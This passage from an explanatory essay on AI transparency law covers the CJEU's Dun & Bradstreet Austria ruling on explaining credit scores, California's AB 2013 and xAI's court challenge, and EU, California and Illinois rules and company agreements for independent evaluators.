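Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little, and that little was apparently wrong. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the company still told her nothing more.

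A court in Vienna then had to decide how to enforce that ruling. It appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check her result. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

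The Court of Justice reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of the company's system does not excuse it from giving an explanation.

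This is Nissenbaum's paradox applied to a single decision. The expert's list described the system accurately but was of little use to CK. The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, one telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is short and gives a competitor little to copy.

But there may be many changes that would have reversed a refusal, and the company chooses which to report. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data at issue. A company that had used all three could tell a customer that a different address would have helped and not mention her sex, even though her sex might be the better ground for a complaint. The judgment guards against this by requiring that the customer can understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court of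 Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds "and how they have been used". Even so, she can't tell whether the explanation is complete.

Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK a result that differed from its actual profile of her, so she had reason to doubt its explanations. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the difference, but it did not give her a general right to whatever she would need to check that explanation herself.

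If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court should look for a way to inform the customer while protecting the secret, and should not refuse her all information. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR forbids such a blanket exclusion.

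The procedure eases Burt's paradox because the company discloses its formula only to officials, whom the GDPR binds to professional secrecy. The company also no longer decides what is too secret to share. But the customer has to trust officials who have seen evidence she hasn't. The officials also have to understand that evidence, and the Vienna court needed an expert to do so. The procedure is also slow. CK won her case in October 2019 but was still trying to enforce the ruling more than five years later, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract.

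### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires information about a whole AI system instead of one decision. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI that is available to Californians have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the twelve topics it must cover, which come down to:

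- where the datasets came from, who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how they serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
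- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the California law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. In its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson, 2026). The day after suing, it published a limited summary that it considered safe to disclose.

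On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims, as required for an injunction.

The judge found xAI's trade secret claim too general. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter competitively, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. xAI was in an awkward position because it had to describe its secrets precisely enough to prove they existed. Courts can hear such evidence in confidence, so this difficulty need not defeat the claim permanently.

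In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) identifies another weakness in the company's case: OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted training data summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will probably have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs.

Those summaries may be harmless to the companies because they contain so little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI trained a model on her drawings. The vagueness that protects the company also makes the summary less useful to her, so both paradoxes affect the same document.

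xAI's vagueness claim failed partly because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics. xAI also objected that the law does not define "dataset", but the judge noted that xAI used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

The First Amendment claim came closest to succeeding. American courts test laws that compel speech by one of three standards, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

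- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this test.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, known from the case *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

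The judge decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people compare products, so strict scrutiny did not apply. He chose the intermediate standard over the most lenient one, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. xAI doubted that its disclosures would help consumers at all, but the judge thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

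He left several questions open and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech. Evidence could still show that high-level summaries do little for consumers, that the law demands more than it needs to, or that particular xAI datasets are trade secrets. Whether the summaries help consumers depends on whether people use them, and the experiments on privacy labels suggest that California should not assume they do.

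xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

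The appeals court's choice of standard also matters for other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, though campaigners who oppose the suit think xAI will probably lose. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require disclosure of facts, such as the sources of training data, rather than judgments, such as an assessment of bias. They point out that courts have struck down mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

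This advice makes Nissenbaum's paradox harder to solve. A warning is about the shortest kind of notice, and it is easy to understand because someone has already judged what the facts mean. If states can safely require only the underlying facts, readers have to interpret them themselves or find someone who can.

### Three gaps in data disclosure

Even if AB 2013 survives in court, it may not achieve much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds three gaps between the aims of such laws and their results.

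The first problem has been called a specification gap, meaning that the law asks for the wrong information. AB 2013 makes a developer disclose whether its datasets include personal information. A person who wants to know whether they include her own information would need a service that lets her submit her name or a document and answers yes or no, which no current law requires. Such a service would have to verify who is asking, because otherwise anyone could use it to learn whether someone else's information was in the datasets, without needing to carry out a membership inference attack.

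The enforcement gap in California's AB 2013 is that the law names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, which has penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking some of its transparency rules. A developer that admits to using copyrighted material might be sued for much more than $2,500. Shen and colleagues therefore conclude that breaking the disclosure law could be the rational choice, which is the legal side of Burt's paradox. California does seem to intend some enforcement, since Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money for it.

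Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. For example, if every model that writes news well was trained on copyrighted articles, a reader who objects cannot switch to a comparable model that wasn't.

Campaigners often present data disclosures as nutrition labels for AI. Shen and colleagues argue that food labels work less well than people assume. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency still stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Companies may also over-report to protect themselves. After sesame became a labelled allergen, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalised for listing sesame that isn't there than for omitting sesame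 that is. AI developers could do the same by reporting that every dataset may contain personal or copyrighted material.

AI disclosures are also harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but an outsider with access only to a finished model usually can't establish what its developer trained it on. This is a reason to give someone access to the training data as well as to publish a label.

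### Rules for different readers

Several newer rules and agreements do give different readers different information.

| Rule or agreement | Who learns what | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People learn that they are dealing with AI or looking at a deepfake | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The public gets a summary of a general-purpose model's training data; regulators and companies building on the model get technical documents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
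| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using a high-risk system get instructions, including its limits | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision gets an explanation from the organisation that made it | Depends on the high-risk rules |
| California's SB 53 | The public gets the safety frameworks of frontier developers, with redactions | January 2026 |
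| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors examine large frontier developers every year | 2028 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | Outside evaluators get access inside the company | October and November 2026 |

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 set the dates for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The earlier date covers sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

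Article 50 eases Nissenbaum's paradox by requiring very little disclosure. The notice "You are talking to an AI system" is short, complete and easy to understand, but the reader still depends on other rules to control what the system does with her data. The public summary under Article 53 is closer to AB 2013, except that the EU has issued a standard template, which makes summaries easier to compare. Shen and colleagues expect journalists, academics and charities to explain such documents to everyone else, so the public depends on those groups having the time and money to do it.

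Under Article 13, a software company tells a bank how its credit-scoring system works and where it is unreliable. Under Article 86, the bank then explains its decision to the applicant. This eases both paradoxes, because the bank can read a document that would confuse its customer, and the software company can require the bank to keep it confidential. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas CK's right under the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. But the bank can pass on only what the software company has told it. The phone operator that refused CK might have had the same difficulty, since Dun & Bradstreet had done the scoring.

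Regulators can demand more detailed technical documents than the public can, with less risk of helping competitors. But they need enough expertise to use those documents, and Shen and colleagues warn that government agencies employ few AI specialists.

SB 53 eases Burt's paradox for public documents. Sokhansanj explains that developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, and that the state must leave them out of its own public reports. He calls this a "safety valve" that also makes the law easier to defend against claims like xAI's, though it may weaken transparency. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, but it makes the first decision about what is secret. In the EU, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation must show the disputed material to an authority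 or court.

Readers would have more reason to trust a redacted document if an independent expert had seen the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which outside evaluation and whistleblower protections supplement what companies publish. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

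OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements ease both paradoxes because experts can study details that the public could not follow, while competitors don't see them. The public has to trust that the evaluators are competent and independent, and accept that the company can remove passages from their reports. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators have access only as long as the company allows it.

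An Illinois law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A developer will not be able to end the audits if it dislikes the findings. But if it can choose and pay its own auditor, it may pick a lenient one, and the auditor may be reluctant to report problems for fear of losing a client.
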